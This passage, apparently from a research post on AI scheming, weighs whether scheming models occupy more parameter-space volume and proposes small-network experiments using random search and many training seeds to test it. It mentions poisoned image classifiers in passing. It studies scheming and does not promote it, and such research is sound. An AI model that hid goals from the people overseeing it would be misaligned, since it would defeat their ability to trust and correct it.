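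Researchers could deliberately train a schemer for such a comparison, but it might not be typical of schemers that arise on their own. Extra training examples can shrink the low-loss region, as they did for the poisoned image classifiers, so the measurement could underestimate the volume of scheming.

An experiment on a small network, with no scheming involved, could test whether having many possible goals implies more parameter-space volume. The task would need two solutions, one that stores a specific rule and one that works out the right answer whatever the value of some internal setting. Random search could measure whether the freedom in that setting adds more volume than the extra machinery removes. Training the same network with many seeds would then show whether SGD finds the two solutions in proportion to their volumes.
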